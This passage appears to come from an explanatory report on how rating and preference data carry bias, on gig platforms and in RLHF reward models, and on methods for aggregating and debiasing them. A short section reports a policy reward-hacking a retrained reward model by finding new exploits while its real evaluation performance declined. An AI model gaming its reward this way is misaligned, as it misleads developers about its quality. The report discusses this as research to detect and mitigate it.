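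The test should also vary the quality of the answers, for example by adding a factual error to some of them. A rating format is better only if it reduces the influence of a cue such as dialect by a larger proportion than it reduces the influence of an error. Suppose thumbs-up/down ratings halve the influence of both on the reward. The developer would probably optimise twice as hard to get the same improvement in accuracy, and the bias would return in full.

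Such a test would need about 80,000 independent ratings just to compare stars with thumbs, which is more than the home-services platform's whole dataset. That figure assumes the platform's rates of positive ratings and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.28 to 0.12 in log-odds. Most of those ratings would be wasted on answers that nearly everyone approves of. Only 20,000 would be needed in the best case, where answers split raters about evenly in each format.

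## Does combining many raters remove the bias?

When many people contribute ratings, one unfair rider or annotator has little effect on the average. Opposite biases also cancel out, for example when equal numbers of raters favour men and favour women by the same amount. But a bias in one direction stays in the average.

Suppose customers rate non-White workers 0.07 stars lower for the same work, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars. With $n$ ratings of each group, the standard error of the difference is

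$$0.7 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

With 100 ratings per group, the gap typically varies by 0.10 stars by chance, so a gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. With 10,000, that variation falls to 0.01 stars, and the platform can be almost certain that customers give non-White workers lower ratings. If the platform treats ratings as a measure of quality, the extra ratings only make it more confident in the false conclusion that non-White workers do worse work.

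### When a majority vote enlarges a bias

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers often train reward models to predict the majority's label. Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose two stories about a surgeon are equally good, and each rater independently has a 52% chance of choosing the one with a male surgeon. A majority of three raters chooses that story 53% of the time, a majority of five 54%, a majority of 101 about 66%, and a majority of 1,001 about 90%.

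Few developers would pay 101 people to judge one pair, but even small panels can add noticeable bias once training amplifies their preferences. With an optimisation strength of 10, the idealised formula from earlier turns a 52% preference into 69% male surgeons. The share rises to 77% if each label is the majority vote of three raters, and to 82% with five. Majority voting also strengthens preferences for quality, so a developer could optimise less hard, which would undo some of this increase.

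The same arithmetic makes majorities good at settling facts. If each rater has a 60% chance of spotting which answer contains an error, a majority of 101 raters will identify it about 98% of the time. A majority can even remove bias when one answer is clearly better. If 80% of raters would choose the better answer, and prejudice against the dialect it is written in lowers that to 76%, a majority of 101 will still choose it practically every time. Majority voting therefore does most harm when two answers are about equally good, which probably happens more often as a model improves and its worst answers disappear.

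### Raters who share working conditions

These calculations treat raters as independent, but annotators often work for the same vendor, on the same shifts and with the same material. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction. For example, annotators who spend weeks reading distressing conversations might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort.

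In a simple model, a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing a comforting answer by $\delta$, so the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting answer. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't change that shift.

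Shared conditions also reduce how much each extra rater adds. If raters work in clusters of $n$ people and their judgements within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of raters has to be divided by

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

to get the equivalent number of independent ones. With 1,000 raters in five clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they are worth about 48 independent raters. Expanding the same five clusters to a million people would raise this only to 50. A sixth vendor with different working conditions would add more than all of those people.

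The hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Most evidence that this kind of work causes psychological strain comes from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material all day, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. A company with time-stamped labels and rater identities could check whether preferences drift during a shift, or whether many raters change at once. Checking how often raters agree would not expose the problem, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

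### What platforms can do with many ratings

Averaging, the simplest way to combine ratings, reduces noise but leaves inflation and shared bias unchanged. A median would resist some kinds of bias better. If one rider in ten takes off a star because of a driver's race, and most of the others give five, the driver's median is still five. But after years of inflation nearly every driver's median is five, so the platform couldn't use medians to tell good drivers from mediocre ones.

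New workers have few ratings, so a platform can pull their averages towards the average for all workers, a method that statisticians call shrinkage. If $\bar{x}$ is a worker's average over $n$ ratings and $\mu$ is the average for everyone, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{n\bar{x} + m\mu}{n + m}$$

where $m$ sets how strongly the platform pulls. With $\mu = 4.8$ and $m = 20$, a driver who averages 4.0 over four ratings gets a score of 4.67, while one who averages 4.0 over 500 ratings gets 4.03. This protects newcomers from bad luck. It also halves a racial penalty of 0.07 stars after 20 ratings, but it halves real differences in quality as well, and by 500 ratings 96% of the penalty is back.

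A statistician might predict a newcomer's ratings more accurately by setting $\mu$ to the average for the newcomer's racial group. On the home-services platform, a non-White worker would then start at 4.72 and a White worker at 4.79, so past customers' prejudice would count against the non-White worker before any customer had rated them.

A platform can also give more weight to reliable raters. The statisticians Dawid and Skene devised the standard method in 1979 to combine clinicians' judgements of the same patients. It starts by taking the majority's answer to each question as true and estimating how often each rater is wrong. It then uses those error rates to weight the raters and re-estimate the true answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability $a$ gets a weight of $\log(a/(1-a))$, so one rater who is right 90%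 of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

Giving less weight to raters who often disagree with the majority works well against carelessness, but when most raters share a bias, it can reduce the influence of the fairest ones. Suppose ten people each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and in 20 of those pairs the better answer is in African American English. Seven raters always reject that answer because of the dialect, and the other three always choose it. All ten agree on the remaining 80 pairs. The method treats the seven raters' choices as correct, so it estimates that the three fair raters are wrong 20% of the time and gives them less weight on all 100 pairs.

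Reliability weighting also works best when a few raters give most of the unreliable ratings. In the PluriHarms dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median annotator gave similar requests scores at least 15 points apart in 37% of comparisons. Some of those requests differed in meaning, so the figure overstates the inconsistency, but it suggests that inconsistency is common among ordinary annotators. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so giving them less weight would change the average opinion as well as reduce noise.

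None of these methods accounts for customers who leave no rating. The economists Nosko and Tadelis studied eBay and argued that missing ratings are informative, because buyers who have a bad experience often leave no feedback. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including unrated ones. If two sellers each make 100 sales, one might get 80 positive ratings and one negative, and the other 50 positive and no negative. The second seller scores higher on the usual measure, the percentage of ratings that are positive (100% against 99%), but the first scores higher on Nosko and Tadelis's measure (80% against 50%).

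Counting silence partly corrects for inflation, since a customer who is too polite to leave a bad rating can still withhold a good one, but it doesn't correct for prejudice. If customers are less likely to bother praising a Black worker, counting their silence adds another source of bias to the score. Black workers on Fiverr had 38% fewer reviews than comparable White workers. Counting silence might have put them at a disadvantage, depending on whether they had fewer sales or a smaller share of their customers left reviews.

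| Method | Random noise | Inflation | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Falls as ratings accumulate | Remains | Remains |
| Shrinkage towards the average for all workers | Falls most for new workers | Remains | Falls for new workers, along with real differences, then returns |
| Weighting raters by reliability | Falls, because careless raters count less | Remains if most raters are generous | Remains, and can grow |
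| Counting silence | Changes little | Falls | Remains, and can grow if silence varies by group |

### What a reward model does with a 60/40 split

AI developers rarely choose a voting rule, but training a reward model on pooled labels amounts to using one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the other answers.

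Suppose someone has just failed a job interview and asks a chatbot what to do next. Answer A is a blunt list of steps, B gives the steps with some reassurance, and C offers only reassurance. Most raters (60%) mainly want practical advice, and the other 40% mainly want warmth. The table shows how much each group values each answer on a scale from 0 to 10. In this example, raters always choose the answer they value more.

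| Answer | Value to practical raters (60%) | Value to raters who want warmth (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steps only | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 60% |
| B: steps and reassurance | 7 | 9 | 7.8 | 70% |
| C: reassurance only | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B scores highest because every rater prefers it to C, while the raters who want warmth prefer C to A. The result is good in this case because B also has the highest average value.

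But the result depends on C being in the data. If raters compare only A and B, A wins with 60%. Or suppose the language model writes D instead of C, where D is a longer and even blunter list. Practical raters like D slightly less than A but more than B, and the others like it least of all. A then has a Borda count of 80% and B only 40%. The raters' preferences between A and B haven't changed, but the response the reward model scores highest depends on which other responses the language model wrote.

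Raters can also exploit this rule. If the practical raters pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules under which nobody gains by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one randomly chosen person. With these raters, it would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%.

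Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a majority does more damage. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. Those users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves high-income students a little time, but low-income students may miss information that would have let them afford college. The harm occurs even though nobody in the example is prejudiced against poor students, because the training counts a mild preference and an urgent need equally.

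Pooling doesn't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if raters' personal differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Disagreement does harm when it is lopsided, as in the grants example, where one answer matters enormously to a few people.

### How far can the result stray from average welfare?

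Average value is a common standard for judging these methods. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies it with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and society treats everyone alike, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much of this average a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

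Their analysis assumes that each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, so people choose their preferred option less reliably when they care less. This inconsistency is useful because it lets the labels reflect how strongly raters feel, which they couldn't do if every rater were perfectly decisive. In the interview example, practical raters value A only one point more than B. If they therefore choose A just 73% of the time, while the other raters always choose B, A's share of the vote falls from 60% to 44% and B wins.

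Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and let $s$ measure how decisive raters are. At $s = 5$, a rater comparing the best possible answer with the worst would choose the best 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \times \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

This is about 2.5 when $s$ is 5, and 5 when $s$ is 10. Unlimited data doesn't help, as a version of the grant example shows. Suppose 9% of users value information about grants at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 91% value the grant information at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. At $s = 5$, the small group almost always chooses the grant answer, and the large group rejects it only 55% of the time, so the grant answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other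 answer, but its win rate makes it look no better than the others.

Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If the developer doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can be about twice this minimum when $s$ is large. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. In the example Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, most labels compare one of two answers with a third that the starting model rarely writes. The reward model learns how each of the two compares with the third, but little about which of them is better, even though those are effectively the policy's only options.

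Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked language model may therefore not be the most useful on average. They are also concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the results depend on which pairs users see.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab worked on both papers. The reply analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which limit extreme scores, and focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model gave before RLHF. This focus is reasonable because the exponential result relied on an extreme mismatch. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting labels on their current model's answers, as many already do.

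Gölz and colleagues found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. Without giving each answer a score, it looks for a policy whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other policy the developer allows. Nash learning can still do worse than RLHF in some cases. With decisive raters and answers A, B and C, it always gives A, because A beats each of the others 60 to 40. A's average value is 5.2, compared with 7.8 for B, which RLHF would choose.

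### Protecting the worst-off group

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on pooled labels optimises some aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it. It lists several methods that make the rule more explicit, but describes some of the work behind them as not yet settled practice. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst off.

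In the interview example, this approach chooses B, because the worst-off group's score is 7 under B and only 1 under A. But it would make the same choice if only 1% of users wanted warmth, and 99% of users would each lose a point so that the other 1% could each gain eight. The developer also has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, because a 7 from one group's reward model may not mean the same as a 7 from another's.

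But a chatbot can give different answers to different groups, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Groups can overlap, since one person may be old, female and an expert. Training a separate policy for every combination would spread the data too thinly, so the method keeps one mix of answers per group and gives each user a blend of their groups' mixes. Each comparison a user makes updates the mixes for all their groups. Under the same assumptions about raters, the method eventually matches the guarantee of Nash learning for every group at once, though small groups need more data.

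Brodkey and colleagues tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into one comparison for training and used other people's ratings to measure how satisfied each of six groups would be. For each method, they report the distortion for the group that did worst.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
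| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training: each option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Learning from everyone's pooled preferences raised coffee drinkers' average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-off group, it was worse than handing out the four coffees at random. The other test used six answers to why the sky is blue, and random choice did badly there because two of the answers were false. Those ratings came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 playing sixteen personas, so they are weaker evidence about people.

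The losses are also much smaller than the theoretical limits. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in this test, even though the raters were perfectly decisive, a case in which the worst possible distortion is infinite. The limits describe the least favorable population of raters possible, so they are a poor guide to what a typical developer loses by pooling labels.

Brodkey and colleagues had seen the coffee data beforehand and selected some groups because their preferences differed from the average. The advantage of group-based learning may therefore be smaller for groups chosen in other ways. The chatbot also needs to know which groups a user belongs to. The method satisfies each group's preferences, whatever they are, so a group that prefers stories with male surgeons will get more of them. The developer still has to decide whose views should count and on which questions.

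### Keeping track of individual raters

A developer can also predict what each rater would choose, instead of merging everyone into one score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Davani and others, who found that models that keep individual annotators' views can do better than majority voting on subjective tasks. They also cite *jury learning*, developed by Gordon and others, in which the developer decides who sits on a simulated jury and the model predicts how those people would judge. A developer worried about dialect bias could give half of the seats to speakers of African American English, even if they made up only 5% of the annotators. This can reduce the influence of one group's bias if the data include enough labels from people who don't share it.

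Most public preference datasets don't identify their raters, so Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a method that needs only the labels. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that raters used different standards. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they trained on each kind of label separately, the text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they mixed the labels without marking which was which, the share fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict.

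They then used the ranges to make the reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 20% or 13%, depending on the version, and accuracy on harmless questions fell by only about two percentage points. But the method relies on conflicting labels, so if nearly all annotators mark down a dialect, the range stays narrow.

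### Does preserving disagreement make a better model?

In a third experiment, Ali and colleagues compared several ways of combining their toxicity ratings. On average, 3.1 people had rated each answer, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time. The researchers trained models on five versions of the data and measured how much each version reduced toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity | Number of labels |
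|---|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| The average for each answer, rounded to the nearest option | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| The most common rating for each answer | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 | roughly 260 |

The last count is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement. Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal that developers shouldn't treat as noise.

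The amount of data is a simpler explanation. Keeping every rating gave the model three times as many labels as majority voting and about twenty times as many as requiring agreement. Ali and colleagues didn't include a comparison matched for size, but using one person's rating per answer comes close, because it amounts to keeping every rating and then discarding two thirds of them. That alone weakened the effect by 0.096, more than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and majority voting.

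The results for averaging are also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Averaging gave the model one label per answer and no record of who disagreed, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. It also beat majority voting, which gave the model the same number of labels, probably because averaging used everyone's opinion. With about three raters and five options, often no two people chose the same rating, and the researchers then broke the tie at random. Majority voting was therefore often the same as picking one person's rating, and those two methods had similar results.

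A developer with several ratings per answer should therefore keep them all or average them, and keep the answers that raters disagree about. This helps the model learn from its raters, but it doesn't remove a prejudice they share.

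## Can a bias be corrected after the ratings are in?

If a platform knew that customer bias lowered non-White workers' ratings by an average of 0.07 stars, it could add 0.07 back. But the home-services platform knew only that White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-White workers 4.72, and that gap can reflect differences in the quality of the work and in the customers each group served, as well as bias. To correct for the bias alone, the platform would need to know how large the gap would have been if customers had rated fairly.

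### Equal averages can be the wrong target

The obvious correction is to raise the lower-rated group's scores until the two groups' averages match. Suppose customers rate White workers fairly, giving them an average of 4.79. The table shows the effect of adding 0.07 to every non-White worker's average.

| Non-White workers' average if customers were fair | Actual bias | Result of adding 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
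| 4.79, the same as White workers' | 0.07 | Correct |
| 4.75, slightly lower | 0.03 | 0.04 too high |
| 4.82, slightly higher | 0.10 | 0.03 too low |

The platform sees 4.72 in all three cases, however many ratings it collects.

Leaving the averages alone also assumes that none of the gap is bias. If the platform believes only that the bias is between 0 and 0.07, adding half the gap limits the error to 0.035 in either direction. To do better, the platform needs a separate measure of quality, such as how often a plumber has to come back to fix the same leak.

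The law can also limit corrections. European data protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, so a platform would usually need workers' explicit consent or a specific exemption to use it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race or sex. Adding 0.07 stars to every non-White worker's average looks much like such an adjustment, though it is unclear whether customer ratings count as a test or whether the rule covers platforms whose workers are contractors.

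### What can a platform find in its own ratings?

A platform could instead try to identify the biased customers. Suppose a rider gives five stars to 90% of White drivers and 80% of equally good Black drivers. The platform would need about 200 of that rider's ratings of drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but few people take 400 rides.

Pooling all the riders in an area makes an audit more practical. About 1,600 ratings per group would give the same chance of detecting a gap of 3.5 percentage points, the size of the five-star gap on the home-services platform. But an audit of 100 areas where nobody is biased would find a statistically significant gap in about five of them by chance. Even a correct result shows only that an area's riders favour one group on average, not which ratings to change.

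A platform can run an audit without recording each worker's race. Hannák and colleagues paid people to judge race from profile photos, and a platform could hire an outside firm to do the same and report only totals. The firm would still have to handle sensitive data, but the managers who set pay would never see it.

Discounting suspect ratings works best when unfair ratings look unusual. Uber discounts ratings from riders it considers overly negative or biased, and researchers have designed statistical filters for the same purpose. However, neither approach is likely to catch a four that should have been a five.

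Platforms can also adjust for how lenient each customer is:

$$\text{adjusted rating} = \text{rating} - \text{this customer's average} + \text{everyone's average}$$

Suppose the average rating is 4.8. A strict rider who averages 4.2 gives one driver a four, and a lenient rider who averages 4.9 gives another driver a five. Adjusting for each rider's average changes the ratings to 4.6 and 4.9, so most of the one-star difference came from the riders. This adjustment is a good remedy for the unfairness of drivers having different customers, provided each customer has given enough ratings for a meaningful average.

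This adjustment does little about prejudice. If a rider has had equal numbers of White and Black drivers, all equally good, and gives the White drivers fives and the Black drivers fours, the rider's average is 4.5. The adjusted ratings are 5.3 and 4.3, still a full star apart. The penalty disappears only if all of a rider's drivers have been Black, and the adjustment would then also erase any real difference between those drivers and others.

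Hiding workers' identities would prevent the bias rather than correct it. A site for remote work could replace names and photos with numbers until the customer has rated the job. Hannák and colleagues didn't test this on Fiverr, so it is hard to know how much of the gap it would remove. It wouldn't work for in-person jobs, because a rider needs the driver's photo to get into the right car and a customer meets the plumber who comes to the house.

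### Asking customers to reconsider

A platform can also question a rating before the customer submits it. *Reputation Agent* (Toxtli, Richmond-Fuller and Savage, 2020) presents a tool that checks a written review for complaints about things the worker couldn't control. If it finds one, it displays a message next to the text box, explaining the platform's policy and suggesting that the customer rewrite that part. To train the tool, the researchers had people label 1,000 real reviews for each of three platforms.

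They then asked 480 people to imagine a service that had gone badly through no fault of the worker. In the Uber scenario, a polite driver followed the recommended route but got stuck in traffic, and the passenger missed a meeting and lost a contract. With an ordinary text box, only 10% of participants wrote a fair review, meaning one that didn't blame the driver for the traffic, compared with 70% with the tool. Across the three platforms, participants corrected 67% of the reviews that had started out unfair.

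Each version of the experiment had only 40 participants, but a rise from 10% to 70% is far too large to be chance. The effect on real customers is probably smaller, because the participants hadn't lost a contract and people in a paid study may be unusually willing to rewrite something when told to. The experiment also measured what people wrote, while most platforms act on star ratings.

Some of the objections were reasonable. A quarter of those who refused thought the worker should have done more, for example that a driver should know which roads are congested, whatever the GPS recommends. Another 21% felt that changing the review would be dishonest. So the tool enforces the platform's view of what workers can control, which may be wrong.

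The researchers didn't vary the worker's race or gender, so the experiment can't show whether prompts reduce demographic bias. Prompts might help if customers are quicker to blame a Black driver for traffic. They wouldn't help with a customer who gives four stars and writes "fine", because there is no complaint to question. The instruction the home-services researchers tested, to focus on whether work was good or bad, addresses that case more directly.

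### Matched answers reveal the missing gap

AI developers can get around the problem of the unknown gap by changing only the dialect of an answer, or a name in it, and scoring both versions with the reward model. The content is the same, so a fair model should score them equally. Any difference in the scores comes from bias or from a flaw in the rewriting.

*Rejected Dialects* used pairs like this to measure bias against African American English, although its automatic conversion produced some odd spellings. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* avoids this problem by adding a short statement of identity to an otherwise unchanged answer. One of its reward models, trained on Reddit users' votes on legal advice, preferred an answer that began "I am a woman." to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the sentence to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy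 by as much as 18 percentage points.

The direction of the bias was also surprising. Reward models trained on Reddit data favoured "I am a woman." over "I am a man." and generally favoured "I am black." over "I am white." Those trained on Anthropic's data tended to favour the white version. A developer who added a bonus to offset an assumed bias against women and Black people would have made the Reddit models more biased.

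In the same study, the language models had different leanings about these statements before preference training, but converged on similar ones after training on the Reddit votes. This suggests that the bias came from the labels, whereas the earlier evidence on dialect and values suggested a larger role for pretraining. Both can be true, because Reddit users often mention who they are when they give advice, while few preference labels involve African American English.

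### Retraining on matched pairs

Developers can use matched pairs for training. *Detecting Prefix Bias* made three copies of every comparison, added randomly chosen identity statements to the two answers in each, and kept the original label. Each statement then appeared about equally often on winning and losing answers, so it didn't help the reward model predict which answer won.

This nearly eliminated the preference between "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", with almost no loss of accuracy on the original data. Training with racial statements also reduced gender bias, though less than training with gender statements. That is encouraging because developers can't list every cue in advance. But every statement was a short sentence at the start of an answer, so a reward model could learn to ignore the opening sentence and still be biased about dialect.

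*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) labels some pairs of answers as ties to teach the reward model that the differences between them don't matter.

Other researchers retrained reward models on comparisons in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five stylistic features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three people on about 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. To make the retraining comparisons, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the rejected one.

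Disagreement fell to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But the average hides two failures:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
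| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The original reward models had rewarded agreement less than people did, and lists about as much. Retraining reduced both preferences anyway, because the losing answer in every new example had the feature. With only about 100 pairs per feature, increases of four or five points could be chance. But they occurred in the two cases where there was no excess preference to remove. Equalising averages would overshoot in the same way if some of the gap were real.

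The lesson for demographic cues is to use neutral training pairs. If a developer used African American English only in winning answers to offset a bias against it, the reward model could end up scoring answers in that dialect higher regardless of quality. Human preferences are also the wrong target for these cues. Bharadwaj and colleagues could reasonably treat people's liking for lists as a standard, but if people dislike a dialect, a reward model that matched their preferences would preserve the prejudice.

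### How much quality does debiasing cost?

Results so far suggest that a reward model can be debiased with little loss of overall accuracy, though it may become less accurate on particular kinds of answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections for length bias improved accuracy when the better answer was shorter, but often reduced it when the better answer was longer, as can happen when the longer answer is more complete. The paper's own method adjusts particular neurons while the reward model is scoring. It improved accuracy for three biases, including length, without hurting overall performance, but backfired for a fourth, which was related to paragraphs.

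A corrected reward model can also have other weaknesses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained to resist the exploits a policy had found. Its accuracy stayed about the same. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the policy's reward kept rising while its results on a separate evaluation improved and then got worse, as with the original reward model. Most of the exploits were new. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is meant to speed up the search for a reward model's unwanted cues by automating it. The method then adds those cues to rejected answers for retraining, but someone still has to decide which cues are unrelated to quality.

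Demir and colleagues corrected the policy's training instead of the reward model. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in whether the user was male or female, or black or white. Most of their reward model's bias toward white and male users cancels out in training. But the model also scored answers higher, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, when they were paired with the version of the question that had prompted them, and that part doesn't cancel.

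Their best method compares the answers written for a woman with the answers written for a man, after swapping words such as "he" and "she" so that both sets refer to a woman. The reward model scores both sets against the woman's question:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average score of answers written for her} - \text{average score of his answers, reworded for her}$$

Training penalises the square of this gap and of the equivalent gap for the man's question. Both sets of answers go with the same question, so any bonus the reward model gives to one gender cancels out.

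The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with four corrections. Ordinary training made the model more helpful but also more biased. All four corrections slowed the growth of bias without stopping it, and reached about the same reward as ordinary training on questions that mentioned no demographic group. Doubling the weight on the best method's penalty narrowed the gap in one test of discrimination, but reduced the reward and the quality of the answers.

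The corrections also had side effects. One averaged an answer's scores under both versions of the question, and the model began adding whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender. With another, the model did well on yes-or-no tests of discrimination but inserted short demographic phrases into longer answers. A developer who ran only the yes-or-no tests would have missed this.

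Rewriting an answer shows how a model treats two groups, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is justified. Of the 2,582 pairs of questions, 1,737 called for the same answer, such as cooking instructions, and 379 called for different answers, such as lists of notable male or female filmmakers. The researchers accepted either approach for the other 466, such as advice before a blind date.

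### Can developers balance the groups instead?

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the equal-averages remedy to reward models. As the model learns from people's choices, a penalty pushes it to be equally confident in those choices for every demographic group. This is right if the groups' choices are equally predictable. But if people disagree more about answers to one group's questions, the model should be less confident about those answers, and equalising its confidence would introduce an error.

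The researchers trained on PRISM, a dataset that records who its raters are, and tested the result on questions that can lead a model to rely on stereotypes. The bias score for Google's Gemma-2-2b, where 0 means no stereotyping, fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on the same questions slipped from 63.9% to 63.2%. The size of the drop in bias depended heavily on the definition of fairness used, as two other definitions lowered the score only to 10.6 and 13.0.

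This is promising, but the comparison was with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Some of the improvement may have come from the PRISM data itself. Choi and colleagues also prove that training can increase a policy's unfairness by at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the starting model. If unfairness is a difference between two probabilities, it can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once $D_{\text{KL}}$ reaches half a nat.

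A simpler approach gives more weight to underrepresented raters. Suppose a fair group of raters would choose an answer in a certain dialect 50% of the time. If 900 labels come from a group that chooses it 46% of the time and 100 come from a group that chooses it 50% of the time, the pooled share is 46.4%. Counting each of the 100 labels nine times gives the groups equal influence and raises the share to 48%, which removes almost half of the bias. But the result is as noisy as one from about 360 equally weighted labels. Reweighting also wouldn't help if both groups had the same bias.

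*PAFO* (2026) finds that people with uncommon preferences get worse reward models even when the model receives information about each user, because the majority's labels dominate training. It proposes training a specialised version for each group, then merging what the versions have learned into one model. The developer needs to know people's groups only during training, so a deployed chatbot has to handle less sensitive data.

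### A penalty that is just large enough

If a developer knows which trait it wants to limit, it can subtract points for that trait during training. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for the smallest penalty that stops training from making a trait more common. They intended it for sycophancy, but it also works for the stories about surgeons.

Recall that training with strength $\beta$ gives an answer with reward $r$ a weight of $e^{\beta r}$. It multiplies the odds of a trait by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average weight of the starting model's answers with the trait and $m_0$ the average weight of those without it. The developer should subtract

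$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

from the reward of every answer with the trait. This divides the odds by the same factor, so the trait ends up exactly as common as it was in the starting model. If training would have made the trait rarer, the penalty is zero.

In the surgeon example, a $\beta$ of 10 multiplied the odds by 2.2, so the formula gives a penalty of $\log(2.2)/10$, or about 0.08. This cancels the advantage that raters gave to stories about men. Every story about a man loses the same amount, so training still favours the better ones over the worse. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't make the trait more common, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

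The penalty must change with the strength of optimisation. In the earlier example, where answers with the trait usually won narrowly but occasionally lost badly, the right penalty is zero at a $\beta$ of 0.05 and 0.39 at a $\beta$ of 10. The right penalty can also differ for every question, and calculating each one would take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest one penalty for all questions, which keeps the trait from increasing on average, though it may still rise on some questions and fall on others.

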